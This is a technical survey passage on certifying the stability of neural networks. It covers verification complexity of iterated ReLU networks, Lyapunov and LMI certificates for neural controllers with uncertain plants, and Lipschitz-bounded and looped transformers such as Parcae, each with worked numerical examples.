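In the row about choices, Hoare's system requires both alternatives to establish the same condition before the program continues. Similarly, switching freely between two stable networks is safe if both have the same Lyapunov function. A separate certificate for each network isn't enough, as the alternating matrices from Manchester and colleagues showed.

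The last row shows the largest difference. A limit on the Lipschitz constant of a feedforward network excludes every steeper function, and contraction excludes permanent storage of a bit, whatever constructs the designer uses. A closer comparison is with a programming language that has only counted loops, where the program fixes the number of repetitions before each loop starts. Every program in such a language stops, but the language cannot compute some computable functions. The standard example is the Ackermann function, which grows faster than any function these programs can compute.

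Knuth's position suggests how to handle the exceptions. The bistable cell violates the contraction rule, but its state stays between −1 and 1 and its resting states are known, so a designer could allow it as a part with its own certificate. Any contracting network that it feeds would still have a bounded state, though the long-run state of the combination would depend on its starting point.

Specifications are harder to carry over from programming to neural networks. A programmer can replace one sorting procedure with another that meets the same specification, and the program will still be correct. If an engineer replaces one layer with another that has the same input range and gain, the stability certificate still holds, but the network will almost certainly give wrong answers. Training adjusts all the layers together and produces no written statement of what each one should do. The joining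 rules can therefore use the parts to prove that the network is stable, but not that its answers are correct.

The proofs also differ in how much detail they lose when parts are combined. A programmer can include as much detail as they like in the condition between two program statements, so a proof about a long sequence need not lose any. A gain reduces each part to one number, and the ten pairs of layers above show how large the resulting error can be. Passing a matrix or a set of possible states from part to part preserves more detail but needs more computation.

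Dijkstra's original argument also concerned people, who understand a static text better than a process that unfolds in time. Nobody reads a network's weights the way they read a program, so restricting a network's structure helps only if it makes the proofs easier for a computer or the guarantees stronger.

### Why unrestricted iteration defeats verification

By the one-loop theorem, a whole program can be written as a single repeated block. A recurrent network without outside input has the same form, since it applies one fixed function repeatedly. Bournez, Cohen and Wurm (2026) show in *Iterated Narrow Networks* that for every Turing machine, the standard mathematical model of a computer, there is a very small ReLU network of this form that reproduces its computation exactly. These networks have at most four neurons in any layer and a state of four numbers between 0 and 1. A single fixed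 network can run any program if the starting state encodes the program and its data.

The network stores a string of bits as one number in base 4, writing 1 for a zero and 3 for a one. The string "10" becomes the digits 3 and 1, which represent 3/4 + 1/16 = 0.8125. The network removes the first digit by multiplying by 4 and subtracting 3, which leaves 0.25, the code for the remaining "0". The gap between the digits 1 and 3 lets a continuous function tell them apart.

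Verifiers usually check a box of starting states, and nearly all the numbers in a box contain forbidden digits. A continuous function can convert the whole box into valid codes only by mapping everything to the same code. Bournez and colleagues instead use the fourth number as a flag, which rises above zero as soon as the computation reads a forbidden digit and never falls back. A verifier can then check whether any state in the box leads to a given result with the flag still at zero.

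The difficulty of that question depends on the time limit:

- If the limit is written in unary, as a string of T marks, the problem is NP-complete.
- If the limit is written in binary, a short number can allow billions of steps. The problem is then NEXP-complete, and no algorithm can solve every case in polynomial time.
- Without a limit, no algorithm can decide every case.

All of this happens with known weights. Wurm's theorems about boxes of weights concern a separate source of difficulty. Limiting the width doesn't help either, because verifying even a single pass through a feedforward network of width four is NP-complete.

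The construction depends on shifting a stored string, and each shift multiplies differences by 4, so an error of one millionth reaches full size within ten steps. The theorem therefore requires exact arithmetic, whereas a number with 24 binary digits can hold only 12 base-4 digits. On real hardware the network has finitely many states, so the question is decidable in principle, though there may be far too many states to check.

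A contracting network cannot stretch differences like this. Suppose a network maps the same four-dimensional cube into itself and contracts at rate 0.9. Two points in the cube are at most 2 apart, so after 51 steps every trajectory is within 0.01 of the single resting state. If the unsafe region is more than 0.01 from that state, only the first 51 steps need checking. Checking them can still take a lot of computation, but the number of steps is known in advance. Bournez and colleagues believe, but have not proved, that the two harder cases also disappear when the network is only guaranteed not to increase distances.

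### What a design discipline would need

A method for building stable networks from parts could take five elements from this comparison.

1. **Permitted parts.** Each part needs a certificate of its own, either from a test on its weights or from a parameterization that guarantees it, as with recurrent equilibrium networks and orthogonal layers.

2. **Stated input ranges and gains.** A gain is useful only for inputs on which it holds. In the loop with gains 0.8 and 1.1, suppose that the gains also limit peak values, but that the first part's certificate covers only inputs up to 5. The total input can be 8.3 times the outside signal, so the outside signal must stay below 0.6. A user who knew only the two gains would miss this limit.

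3. **Joining rules.** The method needs a rule for every connection it allows, including switching. A loop without a contraction, gain or passivity condition would be forbidden, much as a go to without a proof rule would be. The rules also make changes cheaper. After retraining the second part of the loop, the engineer has to check only that its gain is still at most 1.1 over the stated range.

4. **An expressiveness result.** The designer should know which functions the permitted parts can and cannot represent. Recurrent equilibrium networks partly meet this need, because they contain all stable linear systems and the earlier classes of contracting networks. But training also has to find the right member. As Colbrook, in *Stable and Accurate Neural Networks*, warns, the existence of a stable and accurate network does not imply that an algorithm can compute it.

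5. **An independent check.** Mills argues that quality must be built into a design and that no amount of testing can add it later, yet he still requires inspection. The same applies to networks, because an error in the training code, or rounding after training, can invalidate a guarantee that is correct on paper. A separate program should read the finished weights and recompute every inequality.

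The rules also need to be tested. Tausworthe tried his programming standards on a real project while writing them, and found that some that had sounded good had the opposite effect. For networks, a trial would have to measure how much each restriction reduces accuracy and how much the joined bounds exceed the true sensitivity.

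## Certifying a neural controller together with an uncertain plant

The small-gain theorem describes a plant by a single number, its gain, but a control engineer usually knows the plant's equations and is unsure of only a few constants in them. The network's weights are fixed after training, so the parameter set contains only plant constants. The engineer wants to know from which starting states the system returns to the equilibrium for every value in that set.

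### A clipped controller

Take a plant with one state and one uncertain constant,

$$x(t+1) = a\,x(t) + u(t), \qquad a \in [0.9, 1.3],$$

and a controller with two ReLU neurons,

$$u = 1 - \mathrm{ReLU}(x+1) + \mathrm{ReLU}(x-1).$$

The controller outputs −x when x is between −1 and 1. It outputs −1 when x is above that range and 1 when x is below it, like a motor at its limit.

For |x| ≤ 1, the next state is (a − 1)x. The multiplier lies between −0.1 and 0.3, so the state shrinks to at most 30 per cent of its size. For x > 1, the next state is ax − 1, which is always above −x and is below x exactly when (a − 1)x < 1. This condition always holds for a ≤ 1, but at a = 1.3 it holds only for x < 10/3. Negative states behave the same way, so |x| decreases for every a in the range whenever 0 < |x| < 10/3, and V = |x| is a Lyapunov function there. Starting from 3, the state falls below 0.1 within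 ten steps even for the worst a.

At a = 1.3 the state 10/3 maps to itself. Any larger state grows, because its distance from 10/3 increases by 30 per cent at each step even with the controller already at its maximum output. The loop therefore cannot have a global certificate, but it can have a certified region of attraction, a set of starting states from which it provably converges.

The size of that region depends on the parameter range. If the largest possible a, a_max, is above 1 but below 2, the limit on |x| is 1/(a_max − 1). This limit is 10 if the range ends at 1.1 and 2 if it ends at 1.5. Since V = |x| does not involve a, the guarantee also holds if a changes at every step.

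### Slope bounds and an LMI

*Stability Analysis using Quadratic Constraints for Systems with Neural Network Controllers* (Yin, Seiler and Arcak, 2020) computes such a region for a linear plant and a feedforward network of any depth. As in absolute stability theory, it bounds each activation function between two straight lines. The lines pass through the neuron's operating point at equilibrium and need to bound the function only on a limited interval. For tanh, the slopes are 0 and 1 if the input can be anything, but 0.76 and 1 if it stays between −1 and 1.

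The method has five steps:

1. Guess how far the input of each first-layer neuron can move from its equilibrium value.
2. Use interval bound propagation (IBP) to bound the inputs of all later neurons.
3. For each neuron i, find the slopes $\alpha_i$ and $\beta_i$ of the enclosing lines on its interval.
4. Look for a positive definite P and positive numbers $\lambda_i$ such that $V = \Delta x^\top P\,\Delta x$ satisfies

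$$V(x^+) - V(x) + \sum_i \lambda_i(\Delta w_i - \alpha_i\Delta v_i)(\beta_i\Delta v_i - \Delta w_i) < 0$$

for all nonzero deviations, where Δx, $\Delta v_i$ and $\Delta w_i$ are the deviations of the state and of the neuron's input and output from equilibrium.

5. Require that every state with V ≤ 1 respects the guess from step 1.

Each product in the sum is nonnegative while the neuron stays in its interval, so V must decrease. The conditions in steps 4 and 5 are LMIs in P and the $\lambda_i$. If a solver finds P and $\lambda_i$ that satisfy them, every trajectory that starts in the ellipsoid V ≤ 1 converges to the equilibrium.

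For the clipped controller, suppose we guess that |x| ≤ r for some r above 1. At equilibrium the first neuron has input 1 and output 1, and its slopes lie between 1/r and 1. The second has input −1 and output 0, and its slopes lie between 0 and 1 − 1/r. The LMI then has a solution exactly when r < 2/a.

| Largest a in the range | True limit on \|x\| | Limit from the LMI |
|---|---|---|
| 1.1 | 10 | 1.82 |
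| 1.3 | 3.33 | 1.54 |
| 1.5 | 2 | 1.33 |

The LMI finds less than half of the true region at a = 1.3 because it allows the first neuron to have its lowest slope while the second has its highest. The first reaches its lowest slope only at x = −r, and the second reaches its highest only at x = r, so the two can't occur together. IBP makes the same kind of error with shared weights.

Bounding the controller as a whole removes the loss. For |x| ≤ r, the ratio of u to x lies between −1 and −1/r, so the state's multiplier is at most a − 1/r, which is below 1 for every r up to 10/3. *Certifying Incremental Quadratic Constraints for Neural Networks via Convex Optimization* (2020) writes the Lyapunov condition in this form, using only the state and the network's final output. The bound on the ratio is obvious for two neurons, but finding a good one for a large network is a separate verification problem.

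This theorem of Yin and colleagues assumes a known plant. If one P and one set of $\lambda_i$ work at both a = 0.9 and a = 1.3, they also work for every a in between, by the corner test for common Lyapunov functions. A second theorem covers plants with time delays, unmodelled dynamics or nonlinear parts. It describes each of these components with an integral quadratic constraint, an inequality on the component's input and output signals summed over time. Yin and colleagues illustrate their method on networks that balance an inverted pendulum and steer a vehicle with uncertain actuators. *Controller Design for Bilinear Neural Feedback Loops* (2025) uses related constraints to design controllers with LMIs, a method that introduces some conservatism.

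### A Lipschitz limit for the controller

An engineer can also fix the plant's range first and work out which networks would be safe. Talukder and Kumar (2021), in *Robust Stability of Neural Network-controlled Nonlinear Systems with Parametric Variability*, do this for nonlinear plants in continuous time. They split the controller into a linear part and a network,

$$u = Kx + \rho(x), \qquad \rho(0) = 0,$$

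and require the network ρ to have a Lipschitz constant of at most L. The linear part K and the plant with its nominal constants form a linear loop. Everything else counts as a disturbance to this loop, including the network, the plant's nonlinearity and the variation of its constants. A quadratic inequality bounds each disturbance, and a Lyapunov argument combines them.

Their algorithm searches for K, L and a set S of starting states that together maximize

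$$\mathrm{vol}(S) + \mathfrak{w}L,$$

where vol(S) is the volume of S and the weight 𝔴 sets how much room for training is worth compared with a larger region. The problem is not convex, so the algorithm finds only a local optimum. Reinforcement learning then trains the network within the limit L. Talukder and Kumar contrast this with an earlier method that has to solve a matrix optimization problem at every training step.

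The guarantee is that, for every network within the limit and every starting state in S, the state stays in a given safe domain and converges to the equilibrium, even if the plant's constants change arbitrarily within their set.

The same reasoning works in discrete time for the example. With u = −kx + ρ(x),

$$|x^+| \le (|a-k| + L)\,|x|.$$

The best k is the middle of the range, 1.1. Then |a − k| is at most 0.2, and every network with L < 0.8 stabilizes the plant from any initial state.

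The clipped controller corresponds to a ρ with slope 0.1 for |x| < 1 and slope 1.1 outside, so the Lipschitz limit certifies it only up to |x| = 1. But the inequality above only requires a bound on the ratio |ρ(x)|/|x|, which is 1.1 − 1/|x| beyond 1 and stays below 0.8 until |x| = 10/3. The Lipschitz limit excludes 70 per cent of this larger region because it bounds the difference between any two outputs, while the proof only needs a bound on each output's distance from zero. However, the Lipschitz limit is easy to enforce in training.

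### Learning a Lyapunov function and checking it

The level sets of a quadratic V are ellipsoids, which can fit the true region badly. Many researchers therefore train a second network to serve as V. The training loss penalizes sampled states at which V is not positive or does not fall. A low loss on samples does not prove that V meets these conditions everywhere, so a verifier then searches the whole region for a counterexample. If it finds one, the training program adds it to the data and trains V again. This repeats until the verifier proves that no counterexamples remain.

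The verifier may be an SMT solver, which decides whether a formula of logic and arithmetic has a solution. The formula states that x is in the region and V(x⁺) ≥ V(x), so V is valid if the formula has no solution. The verifier may instead use branch and bound, which divides the region into boxes, bounds V(x⁺) − V(x) on each, and divides a box again if its bound is inconclusive. Yarbrough, Wayment and colleagues (2026) report in *Hyperlyve* that Yang and co-authors used branch and bound in 2024 with α,β-CROWN, a verifier that runs on graphics processors.

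For the example, V = |x| is itself a small ReLU network, since |x| = ReLU(x) + ReLU(−x). Consider the box with x in [2, 2.2] and a in [0.9, 1.3]. IBP puts ax in [1.8, 2.86] and u in [−1.2, −0.8], so the next state could be as large as 2.06. Some states in the box are only 2, so the result is inconclusive. Cutting the box at 2.1 settles it:

| x | Upper bound on the next state | Smallest x in the box |
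|---|---|---|
| [2, 2.1] | 1.83 | 2 |
| [2.1, 2.2] | 1.96 | 2.1 |

The boxes have to become narrower towards 10/3, where the true decrease falls to zero. About 31 boxes cover the states from 1 to 3.3, and each further decimal place in the upper limit (3.33, then 3.333) takes about 16 more.

### The plant constant as an extra state

Those boxes already treat a as a second coordinate. One can make this explicit by adding the constant to the state:

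$$x(t+1) = a(t)\,x(t) + u(x(t)), \qquad a(t+1) = a(t).$$

The enlarged system has no uncertain constants, but every point with x = 0 is an equilibrium, whatever the value of a. V therefore has to be zero on that whole line segment and positive elsewhere.

V may now depend on a, and the certified region lies in the plane of x and a. In the example, the region is all points with (a − 1)|x| < 1, so the limit on |x| is 10 at a = 1.1 and 10/3 at a = 1.3. An engineer who knows only the range of a must use the smallest limit over that range. If a later measurement shows that a is at most 1.1, the engineer can use the limit of 10 without a new proof.

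This region is valid only if a is constant. A state of 8 is safe while a stays at 1.1, but if a rises to 1.3, the next state is 9.4 and the loop diverges. If a can change over time, certifying stability requires a common Lyapunov function, such as V = |x|.

Each extra constant adds a dimension to the verifier's search space. If V is convex and the next state is affine in a, the corner test replaces that dimension with two checks on fixed plants. This works for V = |x|, but a trained V is rarely convex.

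### Regions of attraction for uncertain plants

In *Safe and Robust Domains of Attraction for Discrete-Time Systems*, Serry, Fitzsimmons and Liu (2026) train V to approximate a function that is 0 at the target, below 1 wherever every admissible disturbance leads safely to the target, and 1 everywhere else. They generate the training data using 1,000 to 3,000 random disturbance sequences for each starting state. The proof's validity does not depend on these samples, because α,β-CROWN afterwards checks that V decreases over all states and parameter values jointly.

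They tested four uncertain systems with two or three states. For three of these systems, they also trained a network on the plant with its constants fixed at the centre of the range.

| System | States | Uncertain quantity | Time to verify | Network trained without uncertainty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two-machine power system | 2 | damping, 0.25 to 0.75 | 19.5 s | failed |
| System with slow convergence | 2 | coefficient, 1 to 2 | 38.6 s | passed |
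| Pinned rod with limited torque | 3 | pin's distance from centre, 0.46 to 0.54 | 43.0 s | failed |
| Benchmark with a rational formula | 2 | coefficient, −0.15 to 0.15 | 42.3 s | not tried |

With the uncertainty included, their networks gave the largest certified regions in the first three systems. The networks trained without uncertainty gave larger regions when the constants stayed at their central values, so robustness reduces the size of the region. In the benchmark, the new region was larger than an earlier one from a parameter-dependent Lyapunov function, even though the new result allows the parameter to vary and the earlier one assumed it was constant.

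None of these four plants has a neural controller. The rod, for example, uses linear feedback. The only network in each proof is V.

### Exact checks of ReLU Lyapunov functions

Yarbrough and colleagues certify loops that do contain neural controllers, but with known plant constants. Their V is a ReLU network, which divides the state space into regions with flat faces and is affine on each. Their program, Hyperlyve, finds these regions by crossing from one to the next through the shared faces, with many processors working in parallel. In each region it makes two checks:

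- An affine function has its minimum at a corner, so V is positive throughout the region if it is positive at all the corners (apart from the equilibrium itself).
- The plant runs in continuous time, $\dot x = f(x)$, so V changes at the rate $\nabla V\cdot f(x)$. The gradient ∇V is constant in the region, and branch and bound has to deal only with f.

The method is exact, meaning that with unlimited computing time it accepts every valid V and rejects every invalid one. The table gives the time in seconds that Hyperlyve and three other tools took to find and certify a Lyapunov function, with a limit of one hour. The times for Li and co-authors' method, published in 2025, include estimating the region.

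| System | States | Fossil | LyZNet | Li and co-authors | Hyperlyve |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pendulum, neural controller | 2 | 703 | 318 | 595 | 11 |
| Lorenz weather model | 3 | timeout | 251 | 425 | 43 |
| Two-link robot arm, neural controller | 4 | timeout | timeout | no usable result | 3,194 |
| Epidemic in a network | 5 | 112 | not run | not run | 10 |
| Epidemic in a network | 10 | timeout | not run | not run | 77 |

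The arm's controller has four layers of 64 neurons. The certified domain allows each joint angle to deviate by up to π/8 radians (22.5 degrees) and limits each angular velocity to π/8 radians per second.

These times do not compare like with like. Yarbrough and colleagues check that V falls throughout a given domain, while LyZNet and the method of Li and co-authors certify a region of attraction. A trajectory can leave a domain in which V falls. One of the benchmark systems is

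$$\dot x_1 = -x_1 + x_1x_2, \qquad \dot x_2 = -x_2,$$

on the square where both states lie between −10 and 10. A start at (10, 10) leaves the square at once, and $x_1$ climbs to about 8,100 before it returns. The check on the square by itself proves convergence only from the largest level set of V that fits inside. In the epidemic models the states are infected fractions between 0 and 1, so trajectories cannot leave the domain and the difference disappears.

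Adding the plant constants as extra states would not work with this method as it stands, because its proof assumes a single equilibrium. The proof also assumes a smooth closed loop, which rules out the clipped controller because it has two corners.

### Failure near the equilibrium

V does not decrease at the equilibrium, so numerical checks fail near it. In the example, a box with x in [0, w] fails however small w is, because it contains x = 0 and the IBP upper bound on the next state is 1.3w. Boxes that avoid zero must shrink in proportion to their distance from it. Getting ten times closer to zero takes about five more boxes, so any finite number of them leaves a gap next to zero.

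Most tools leave a small neighbourhood of the equilibrium unchecked. According to Yarbrough and colleagues, its radius is about 0.1 (after rescaling) for Li and co-authors' method, 0.01 for LyZNet and 0.0001 for Fossil. Hyperlyve reduces it to 0.000001 because it has to bound only the plant, not V as well. The unchecked region may be harmless in practice, but the numerical check proves only that trajectories reach it, not how they behave inside it.

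A separate proof can cover the neighbourhood. Serry and colleagues first derive a small ellipsoid and a quadratic Lyapunov function from the plant's equations, then enlarge the ellipsoid as far as the verifier can certify. The trained V has to decrease only outside one of its own small level sets, which the verifier confirms lies inside the ellipsoid. In the example, a one-line proof can likewise cover |x| ≤ 1, where the loop is linear with a multiplier between −0.1 and 0.3, and the 31 boxes cover the remaining states.

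### Cost and dimension

The number of boxes grows exponentially with the number of states, just as it does with the number of weights when a verifier splits weight intervals. With ten boxes along each axis, two states need 100 boxes and ten states need ten billion. Each uncertain constant treated as an extra state multiplies the number of boxes by ten.

Yarbrough and colleagues prove that deciding whether a ReLU network is a positive V is co-NP-complete. A single state that violates the condition refutes V, but no known method can quickly prove in every case that no such state exists. They therefore work with the regions of V, whose number depends more on the network than on the dimension. The ten-dimensional epidemic model needed only 107 regions, while the four-dimensional arm needed 3,010 and took forty times as long. A V with few regions is enough for a well-behaved plant, so the method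 can handle some ten-state systems, but this doesn't guarantee that it can handle a ten-state robot.

Another approach is to accept an incomplete test. *Extracting Forward Invariant Sets from Neural Network-Based Control Barrier Functions* (Vaisi, Ferlez and Shoukry, 2025) gives an algorithm that uses a trained barrier function with one hidden layer to find a set that the state never leaves. The algorithm may fail to find a set even if one exists, but any set it returns is correct. In discrete time the state can jump between disconnected pieces of a level set, so the algorithm must also rule out such jumps. The result proves safety but not convergence.

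The LMI methods do not use boxes, and the computation they require grows much more slowly with the number of states. However, they are more conservative, giving a limit of 1.54 instead of 3.33.

### When the plant model is wrong

All these proofs apply to the equations the engineer wrote down. If a is really 1.4, the limit is 2.5, and a trajectory starting at 3 diverges, even though the certificate for [0.9, 1.3] covers that starting point. Widening the range protects against this but shrinks the certified region.

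A wider range does not help if the equations have the wrong form. Suppose the controller acts on a measurement that is one step old. Near the equilibrium the loop becomes

$$x(t+1) = a\,x(t) - x(t-1).$$

The two roots of its characteristic polynomial have product 1, so they cannot both lie inside the unit circle, and small oscillations never die out for any a in the range. The second theorem of Yin and colleagues can include such delays among its perturbations, but only if the engineer thinks to specify them.

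A constant push on the plant makes the equilibrium depend on a. If the plant adds 0.1 at every step, the equilibrium moves to 0.1/(2 − a), which is 0.09 at a = 0.9 and 0.14 at a = 1.3. Talukder and Kumar exclude this case by assuming, as is common, that the equilibrium is the same for all parameter values. The theory of Serry and colleagues allows convergence to a set instead of a point. In the example, if the push can take any value between −0.1 and 0.1, every trajectory that starts with |x| < 3 ends up in the interval from −1/7 to 1/7 or converges to it. Serry and colleagues use a single point in all their experiments, and they describe finding a first certified region around a general set as an open problem.

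Engineers without a reliable model of the plant can learn a certificate from recorded trajectories. Rickard, Abate and Margellos (2025), in *Data-Driven Neural Certificate Synthesis*, train a certificate on trajectories from randomly chosen starting states and bound the probability that it fails on a new trajectory drawn in the same way. Their method covers properties over a fixed number of steps, such as reaching a goal or avoiding an unsafe set, but not long-run convergence.

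The example shows why such data can give only a probability. If the starting states at a = 1.3 are spread evenly between −3.4 and 3.4, about 2 per cent of them lie beyond ±10/3 and diverge, and a sample of 50 trajectories has a 37 per cent chance of including none of these. Even a trajectory that starts at 3.4 reaches only about 4.3 after ten steps, so a short recording might not reveal the divergence.

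## What weight constraints guarantee in transformers

Language models have millions or billions of weights, far more than the neural controllers in certified control loops. Nobody has equations for the world that language models act on, so a certificate can only cover the network itself.

Most language models are transformers. A transformer splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and represents each token by a vector. An attention layer gives each token a weighted average computed from the vectors of other tokens, and a feedforward layer then processes each vector separately. A residual connection adds each layer's output to its input. Most designs also normalize the vectors, or rescale them to a standard size. The last layer gives a score to every possible next token.

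Researchers who constrain the weights of such a network often call the result stable, and they may mean different things:

- Stable training means that the training error falls without sudden jumps or overflow. This is usually an observation about particular runs.
- Bounded activations means that the numbers inside the network stay below some limit for every input.
- Convergence applies to networks that repeat the same layers, and means that the state settles.
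- Robustness to inputs means that a small change in the input changes the output only a little, as a small Lipschitz constant guarantees.
- Acceptable behaviour means that the text is correct and harmless. No inequality on the weights expresses this.

A theorem may also cover only one part of the network. Even if one matrix provably has norm below 1, the layers around it can still amplify their inputs.

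### Why attention has no Lipschitz constant

Suppose each token is a single number. In the simplest form of attention, token i gets the output

$$y_i = \frac{\sum_j e^{x_ix_j}\,x_j}{\sum_j e^{x_ix_j}}.$$

Let the three tokens be 0, s and −s. The first token weights all three equally, so its output is 0. The slope of this output with respect to the first token is (1 + 2s²)/3, which is 1 at s = 1, 67 at s = 10 and 6,667 at s = 100. At s = 10, raising the first token from 0 to 0.1 moves its output from 0 to about 5.8, because weight shifts from the token at −10 to the token at 10.

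*The Lipschitz Constant of Self-Attention* (2020) proves that standard dot-product attention has no global Lipschitz constant. When one token is zero, some of the layer's derivatives grow with the variance of the other tokens, which can be arbitrarily large.

Attention has a finite Lipschitz constant on bounded inputs, and normalizing the vectors first bounds them. But normalization divides by the spread of a vector's entries, so its sensitivity rises as the spread shrinks. Software usually adds a small number to the variance to avoid dividing by zero. If that number is 0.00001, normalization can amplify a difference by a factor of up to 316. Multiplying 24 such factors gives a bound of about $10^{60}$, which is too large to be useful even before counting the rest of the network.

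Several designs change the attention formula instead. One replaces the dot product of two vectors with the negative of their squared distance. According to the survey *Lipschitz Continuity in Deep Learning* (2026), the resulting bound depends on the length of the text but not on the size of the inputs. LipsFormer (2023) uses the cosine of the angle between vectors, centres the vectors without dividing by their spread, and gives the residual connections adjustable weights.

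Another approach is to divide the dot products in attention by d, the number of entries in each vector, instead of the usual √d. Two equal vectors with 64 entries of size 1 have a dot product of 64, which becomes 8 when divided by √d and 1 when divided by d. Large and co-authors, who introduced the modular norm, proved in 2024 that attention with the factor 1/d is 1-Lipschitz when its input vectors have a root-mean-square (RMS) size of 1.

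These designs have not yet produced strong robustness certificates. According to *Lipschitz Thinking* (2026), a review of ten years of Lipschitz networks, no known transformer has been certified against input changes as large as those that convolutional networks tolerate. In the review's assessment, the modified transformers are better suited to stabilizing training than to certifying robustness.

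### Transformers with an enforced bound

In *Training Transformers with Enforced Lipschitz Bounds*, Newhouse, Hess and colleagues (2025) kept a Lipschitz bound on the whole network throughout training. They point out that LipsFormer does not constrain its weight matrices after training starts.

Their method relies on Muon, an optimizer (a rule that turns gradients into weight changes) whose updates have a known, small operator norm. With Muon, even ordinary weight decay strictly limits the norm of each weight matrix. If each step shrinks a matrix by a fraction ηλ and then adds an update of norm at most η, a matrix that starts with norm at most 1/λ stays within that limit. They also tried dividing each matrix by its norm, and a "soft cap" that uses polynomials to reduce the largest singular values while barely changing the small ones. They prove that the soft cap keeps the norm below a chosen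 limit under Muon. They have no such proof for AdamW, a more common optimizer, because its updates have no norm limit.

They removed normalization, used the 1/d attention factor, and averaged each block's output with its input as

$$\frac{N-1}{N}\,x + \frac1N\,\mathrm{block}(x),$$

where N is the number of layers. As with the weighted residual blocks described earlier, the average is 1-Lipschitz if the block is. To bound the whole network, a program first limits the size of the activations in each layer and then uses these limits to bound how much each layer can stretch a difference.

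The largest networks had 145 million parameters and learned to predict the next token in FineWeb10B, a collection of web text.

| Network | Limit on weight norms | Proven Lipschitz bound | Training tokens | Accuracy | Largest activation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unconstrained baseline | none | none | 0.7 billion | 39.4% | 148,480 |
| Constrained | 1 | 10 | 0.7 billion | 21.2% | 14 |
| Constrained, soft cap | 8 | 10¹¹⁰ | 0.7 billion | 36.5% | 292 |
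| Constrained | 16 | 10²⁶⁴ | 2.8 billion | 39.5% | 160 |

The network with a bound of 10 predicts little more than half as many tokens correctly as the baseline does. Matching the baseline takes four times as much text and raises the bound to $10^{264}$. Under the margin rule for classifiers, a lead of 1 would then protect the chosen token only against input changes smaller than about $10^{-264}$, which is far below the smallest positive number that 32-bit arithmetic can represent.

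The bound becomes very large because the weight norms multiply. A feedforward block with two matrices of norm 16 can have a Lipschitz constant of 256. When the block's output is averaged with its input in a 12-layer network, it contributes a factor of 22, and twelve such factors give about $10^{16}$. Attention increases the bound much more, because its own bound grows with the size of the activations, and the limit on that size rises from layer to layer.

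The true Lipschitz constant of the last network may be far smaller. Newhouse and colleagues ran the network on 393,000 tokens and found no activation above 160, which suggests that it operates far from the worst case. But small activations on a sample do not prove a small Lipschitz constant, since two nearly equal inputs could still produce quite different outputs without either output being large.

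Even a bound of 10 is weaker than it sounds, because Newhouse and colleagues measure differences by RMS size. In a vocabulary of about 50,000 tokens, a change δ in a single score has an RMS size of only δ/224, so the bound allows one score to move by more than 2,000 times the RMS change in the input. A Lipschitz constant also guarantees little about large changes to the input, and replacing one word with another can change its vector a lot.

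The evidence about training is more encouraging. The modified network diverged without weight constraints, while the constrained versions trained without any of the usual normalization. Small bounds are also possible on easier tasks. A three-layer transformer with a bound below 2 predicted Shakespeare's text with 60 per cent accuracy and a lower loss than a published baseline (1.29 against 1.47), although Newhouse and colleagues warn that the baseline may not have been tuned carefully.

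The networks trained on web text multiplied their matrices in an 8-bit format, and the bounds do not account for this rounding.

### Parcae

A looped transformer applies the same layers several times, which gives it more depth without more weights. It therefore has a state, and engineers can ask the same questions about it as about a recurrent network, treating each pass through the layers as a time step.

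Training often fails because the state grows from loop to loop. Prairie, Novack and colleagues (2026), in *Parcae*, write the update as

$$h_{t+1} = \bar A\,h_t + \bar B\,e + \bar R(h_t, e).$$

Here $h_t$ is the state after $t$ loops, $e$ is the encoded text, and $\bar R$ contains the attention and feedforward layers. The matrix $\bar A$ sets how much of the old state remains. One earlier design fixes $\bar A$ at the identity, which retains all of the old state, and another learns $\bar A$ without constraints. In the experiments with an unconstrained $\bar A$, its learned spectral radius was 1 or more in the runs that diverged and below 1 in the runs that converged.

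Parcae makes $\bar A$ diagonal, with entries

$$\bar A_i = \exp(-\Delta_i\,e^{a_i}), \qquad \Delta_i > 0,$$

the same exponential decay used earlier for a memory cell. It keeps the spectral radius of $\bar A$ below 1 in exact arithmetic, whatever training does.

Prairie and colleagues compared Parcae with an earlier looped model by Geiping and co-authors, with and without normalization of the state. They trained each version at five learning rates, which set the size of the training steps.

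| Learning rate | Baseline | Baseline with normalized state | Parcae |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.0002 | converges | converges | converges |
| 0.0004 | diverges | converges | converges |
| 0.0006 | diverges | diverges | converges |
| 0.0008 | diverges | diverges | converges |
| 0.001 | diverges | diverges | converges |

Parcae also predicted text better than the earlier looped model, with a perplexity on held-out text of 13.59 compared with 14.23 at 100 million parameters. The largest improvement was 6.3 per cent. Prairie and colleagues tuned the training settings for the older models and reused them for Parcae, so the comparison does not favour their own design. At 1.3 billion parameters, Parcae scored 2.99 points higher on a collection of benchmarks than an ordinary transformer of the same size trained on the same data.

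In a separate test, a 140-million-parameter looped model diverged without the constraint and reached a loss of 2.97 with it. Two further changes, sampling the number of loops for each text and normalizing e, lowered the loss only to 2.95. Even with the constraint, long runs had sudden jumps in the loss after about 170,000 steps, which Prairie and colleagues eliminated by normalizing e.

The theory behind the constraint covers less than the experiments might suggest. Prairie and colleagues derive their stability condition, a spectral radius below 1, after dropping $\bar R$, which leaves a linear system. But $\bar R$ contains all the attention and feedforward layers, and it depends on the state. A single number shows what it can do:

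$$h_{t+1} = 0.5\,h_t - 2\tanh(h_t).$$

The retained fraction is 0.5, so the linear part is stable. Yet from almost every starting point, the state ends up alternating between about 1.03 and −1.03. If the minus sign becomes a plus, the state settles near 4 or −4, depending on where it starts. Both loops satisfy Parcae's condition, but neither is contracting.

Both loops do stay bounded. The tanh term never exceeds 2 in size, so the state cannot remain above 2/(1 − 0.5) = 4.

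### What a small variant of Parcae does

Buehlmaier (2026), in *Spectral Margins and Memory Routing in Looped Transformers*, proves that a variant of Parcae is bounded for the same reason. In this variant, the layers normalize their input before using it, so their total output never exceeds some number B, whatever the state. If ρ < 1 is the largest entry of $\bar A$, then

$$\lVert h_t\rVert \le \rho^t\lVert h_0\rVert + B\,\frac{1-\rho^t}{1-\rho}.$$

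This theorem covers the whole loop, including attention. It also shows that the loop has at least one fixed point, a state that the update leaves unchanged, but not that the state reaches one. The limit depends on the weights through B and can be large, since at ρ = 0.99 it is 100B.

Buehlmaier then examined loops with random starting weights, 32 numbers per token and texts of 16 tokens. When every entry of $\bar A$ was 0.3, nine of ten loops settled. At their fixed points, the derivative of the update had an average operator norm of 1.88 and an average spectral radius of 0.84. A small disturbance could therefore nearly double in one iteration before dying out. When every entry was 0.9, the average norm was 1.07 and the average spectral radius was 0.97, and two of ten loops had not settled after 20,000 iterations.

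Larger loops settled less often, and 29 of 100 loops with 256 numbers per token and entries of 0.9 had not settled in that time. Some may settle later, but the constraint on $\bar A$ does not guarantee it.

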